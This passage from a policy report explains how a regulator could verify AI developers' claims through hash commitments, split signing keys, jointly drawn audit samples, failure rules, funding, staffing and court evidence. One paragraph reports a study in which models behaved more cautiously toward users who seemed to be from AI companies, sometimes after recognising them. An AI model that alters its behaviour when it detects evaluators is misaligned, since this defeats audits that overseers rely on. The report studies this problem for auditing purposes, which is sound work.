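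Brundage and colleagues warn that standards usually take years to update, while AI changes within months. They recommend fixing the general goals and letting the methods change. An agency could adopt today's standard hashes and signatures now and list its approved proof systems in an annex that it can revise quickly.

### Keys and a log

The agency would sign a receipt for every commitment it accepts. Anyone who stole its signing key could forge a backdated receipt for a company that had missed a deadline. The usual protection is a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that makes signatures without revealing the key.

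The agency can also split a key so that no single official can use it. One method hides the key in a curve. Suppose the key is 7, and the agency picks the numbers 2 and 3 at random to make the curve

f(x) = 7 + 2x + 3x².

Five officials each get one point: f(1) = 12, f(2) = 23, f(3) = 40, f(4) = 63 and f(5) = 92. Any three points determine the curve and therefore the key. The first three officials can calculate the key as 3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7. Two officials can't work it out, because curves with many different keys pass through any two points. Real systems work modulo a large prime, and some let three officials sign without ever assembling the key. If each official had an independent 5% chance of losing a share to a thief in a given year (an invented figure), the chance that thieves would get at least three shares that year would be about 0.12%, or 1 in 860.

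The agency could protect its secret test questions with a method that the Confidential Computing Consortium recommends to model owners. The decryption key stays in the security module until an enclave sends an attestation that matches the approved hardware and software. The consortium also warns that attackers can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once they have a quantum computer. That risk matters for reports that may stay sensitive for decades, such as one on a model's help with biological weapons.

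The log needs very little space. If 200 models each had 10,000 checkpoints, their hashes would take up

200 × 10,000 × 32 bytes = 64 megabytes.

An agency that runs the log and also punishes companies could drop a filing and then fine the company for not submitting it. The signed receipt protects the company by showing that it filed. Outside bodies such as universities could also keep copies of the log and countersign its root every day.

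Holding commitments instead of secrets makes the agency a much less attractive target, since a thief would get only hashes. But the agency then relies on the company to keep the data, so the law would have to require companies to keep the files they committed to for a set period.

The agency would still hold some secrets, including incident reports and its own unused test questions. Brundage and colleagues also want regulators to receive unredacted audit reports in some cases. The agency should store these secrets apart from the log, encrypt each report with a separate key and delete anything it no longer needs.

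### Random challenges

If officials choose which parts of a training record to check, a company may suspect them of looking for embarrassment, and a corrupt official could warn the company in advance. The two sides can instead draw the sample together:

1. The company commits to its record, and the agency commits to a secret random number, a.
2. The company sends a number of its own, d.
3. The agency reveals a, and both sides calculate the hash H(a, d). The result determines which segments the agency will check.
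4. The company delivers the data for those segments by a fixed deadline.

The agency chose a before it knew d, so it couldn't target particular segments. A company that learned a early could still try many values of d until the sample missed its false segments. To prevent this, the two sides can add a third number that neither controls and becomes public only after step 2. NIST runs a service that publishes random numbers for such purposes.

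### What should follow a failed check?

The agency and the company need to know before the first check what will happen if a check fails. Suppose one in 10,000 checks of an honest company fails by accident (an invented figure) and an audit consists of 300 checks. At least one check will fail in about 3% of honest companies' audits, but two or more will fail in only about 1 audit in 2,300. A reasonable rule would be to repeat the check after one failure and open an investigation after two. Since a single faulty chip can cause several failures, investigators should look at the hardware logs before accusing anyone.

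Brundage and colleagues want audited companies to be able to correct factual errors, supply missing evidence and respond to preliminary conclusions. The company's response should go on the record, and any remaining disputes should go to arbitration without holding up the audit. A regulator could attach deadlines to these steps, such as five working days to repeat a check and twenty to explain a second failure, after which it could inspect the site. Missing a deadline should count as a failure.

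The agency also has to decide whether the model stays on sale in the meantime. Withdrawing it after every failure would punish honest companies for accidents. The rule could treat failures differently by urgency, since a failed check on the filters that block weapons requests is more urgent than a gap in last year's training record.

### Who is building the tools?

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed a research agreement with OpenMined, whose software ran the double-blind pilots. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), released on 27 March, says they will study ways to test AI while keeping models, data or questions confidential. The results will inform voluntary standards, for example on measuring how much AI raises productivity. The announcement mentions no new duties for developers.

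AVERI, which tested Gemini in Google's pilot, works on the institutions around audits. It was founded by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. Kahn (2026) reported its launch in January in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. AVERI does research and runs first pilots, which others could then repeat on a larger scale. Brundage explains in *The Launch of AVERI* that it isn't trying to become the industry's auditor.

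The British government asked for ideas on securing AI infrastructure in early 2026. The UK Government's *Secure AI infrastructure* describes a joint programme set up by its technology department, the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre to protect model weights and other sensitive assets. The programme will work with industry and academia to develop and test methods, according to the trade association techUK (2026). The programme aims to prevent theft rather than to check companies' claims, but some of the same hardware, such as enclaves, can do both.

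On 24 October, the British government promised the AI Security Institute an extra £120 million, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, calls the institute the best-funded government agency focused on regularly testing leading models. Neither report mentions money set aside for verification tools.

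Philanthropy has paid for much of the software. Good Ventures, a foundation, lists a grant of $10,943,400 over two years to OpenMined for testing frontier models with its PySyft software and secure enclaves. Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving, according to Ohio State University's *Schmidt Sciences & Coefficient Giving*) recommended the grant. It had also recommended $6 million for audit software, according to its *OpenMined software for AI audits*. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists a grant for zero-knowledge audits at the University of Illinois.

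| Recipient | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMined | $10.9 million and $6 million | Philanthropy |
| University of Illinois | $615,000 | Philanthropy |
| AVERI | $7.5 million raised by January 2026 | Donors, including AI company employees |
| AI Safety Fund | More than $10 million | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and foundations |
| UK AI Security Institute | An extra £120 million | British government |
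| CAISI | At least $84 million a year, if Congress agrees | US government |

AVERI's figure comes from The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, and the AI Safety Fund's comes from Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The last row is IFP's proposal. IFP also wants CAISI and industry to lead a consortium that would award grants and prizes, share test hardware and build a pilot data centre that outsiders could fully verify. Under the proposal, the US defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation would run separate research programmes.

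### Staff

Taylor says the American centre's original team was excellent but lacked the funding and access to work inside AI companies. IFP recommends 184 staff. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports that Maurice Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. Chiodo is a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. By Chiodo's standard, an agency with a few cryptographers could check hashes and proofs but not much else.

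States have begun to create registries of auditors, but these don't increase the number of auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose training academic researchers, who already have many of the skills, and accrediting auditors at several levels, with specialities such as biosecurity. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the nonprofit board that inspects the auditors of American listed companies. This body could offer higher salaries than the civil service, have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and revoke the accreditation of auditors who did poor work.

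Small auditors may also turn down the riskiest systems, because a developer could sue over a bad report and the damages would far exceed the auditor's fee. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving limited legal protection to auditors who follow best practice, while taking care that someone remains liable for harm.

### Dependence on the companies

Regulated companies already supply some of the most advanced tools. Google hosted the 2026 double-blind pilot on its own cloud, and Anthropic helped write FlashProve. IFP would ask AI companies to donate hardware for the shared test clusters. An agency can inspect open-source software and keep running it if the supplier loses interest, but a company can change or withdraw a service it hosts. At a minimum, the agency should compile the checking software itself and verify attestations on its own machines.

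OpenMined is a different kind of bottleneck. Both the CAISI agreement and Google's pilot rely on its software, and it has received almost $17 million in two grants from one philanthropic source. PySyft's code is open, but an agency without engineers who know it would struggle to keep using it if OpenMined ran out of money.

Companies that pay their own auditors can shop for lenient ones. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, using standard contracts and doing urgent research into other ways to pay auditors. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body, funded by the leading developers, that would test models they volunteer. Taylor objects that this would put the measurement "inside the institutions being measured".

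A compulsory levy would be better because the companies couldn't choose the auditor or withhold the money. A 0.1% levy on the companies' combined revenue of $84 billion would cover IFP's budget for CAISI.

### Would a court accept a proof as evidence?

A court could probably accept a hash more easily than a zero-knowledge proof. Under Rule 902(14) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a qualified person can certify that a copy of electronic data is authentic, and the drafters' notes describe comparing hashes as the ordinary method. Under the European Union's eIDAS regulation on electronic identification, the date on a "qualified" electronic timestamp is legally presumed to be accurate and the data unchanged. An agency could have an approved provider timestamp its log daily.

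To use a zero-knowledge proof as evidence in court, an agency would probably need an expert witness. When American federal judges decide whether to admit expert evidence, they can consider whether others have tested and reviewed the method, its error rate, the standards that govern its use and how widely experts accept it. Zero-knowledge proofs do well on error rate, since mathematicians can often show that a false proof has a negligible chance of passing. They do less well on standards and acceptance when the software is only months old. Public attempts to break the software and published standards for its use would therefore help the agency's legal case as well as its technical work.

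The company's lawyers could challenge how the proof was produced and checked, for example by asking who wrote the equations, whether the software matched them and who held the agency's keys. They could also object that nobody in court can see the data. Commitments help here, because a judge could order the company to open one in a closed hearing and confirm that the file is the original.

A failed proof is weaker evidence than a valid one, because it shows only that the company didn't produce what the rule required, not that it trained on forbidden data. To punish the company for that failure alone, the agency would need a law that requires companies to supply a valid proof.

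### Verification first, or better tests?

IFP wants governments to develop verification before they need it. If countries wanted a reliable agreement on AI today, it argues, they would probably have to use large-scale inspections or shut down data centres. In nuclear arms control, countries often would not join a treaty until they could verify it. Without better tools, trying to "pace" AI development by slowing only its riskiest parts could in practice mean pausing it. This argument is strongest for international agreements because, as IFP accepts, a government may already be able to enforce rules at home through the threat of legal action.

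One argument for improving tests first is that a precise check of a poor test is of little use. Krywko writes that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit. In an experiment that Transluce published in August, researchers gave models the same tasks but changed who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious with people who seemed to work for AI companies. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer models do not. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says the field doesn't really know how to solve this problem.

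Chiodo would sample models' behavior when they don't detect that they are being observed. Steinhardt replies that random samples of real use don't reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors will probably need both sampling and a way to find problems in advance, and neither depends on a better proof system.

The objection about poor tests doesn't apply to computing totals, data lists or hidden training runs, which an agency can check without testing the model's behaviour. Another reason to start with commitments is that nobody can add them later. If a developer commits to a model in 2027 and has to keep the weights, an agency can run a better test on the same model in 2029. Expensive proofs of test scores can wait until the tests are good enough to justify them.
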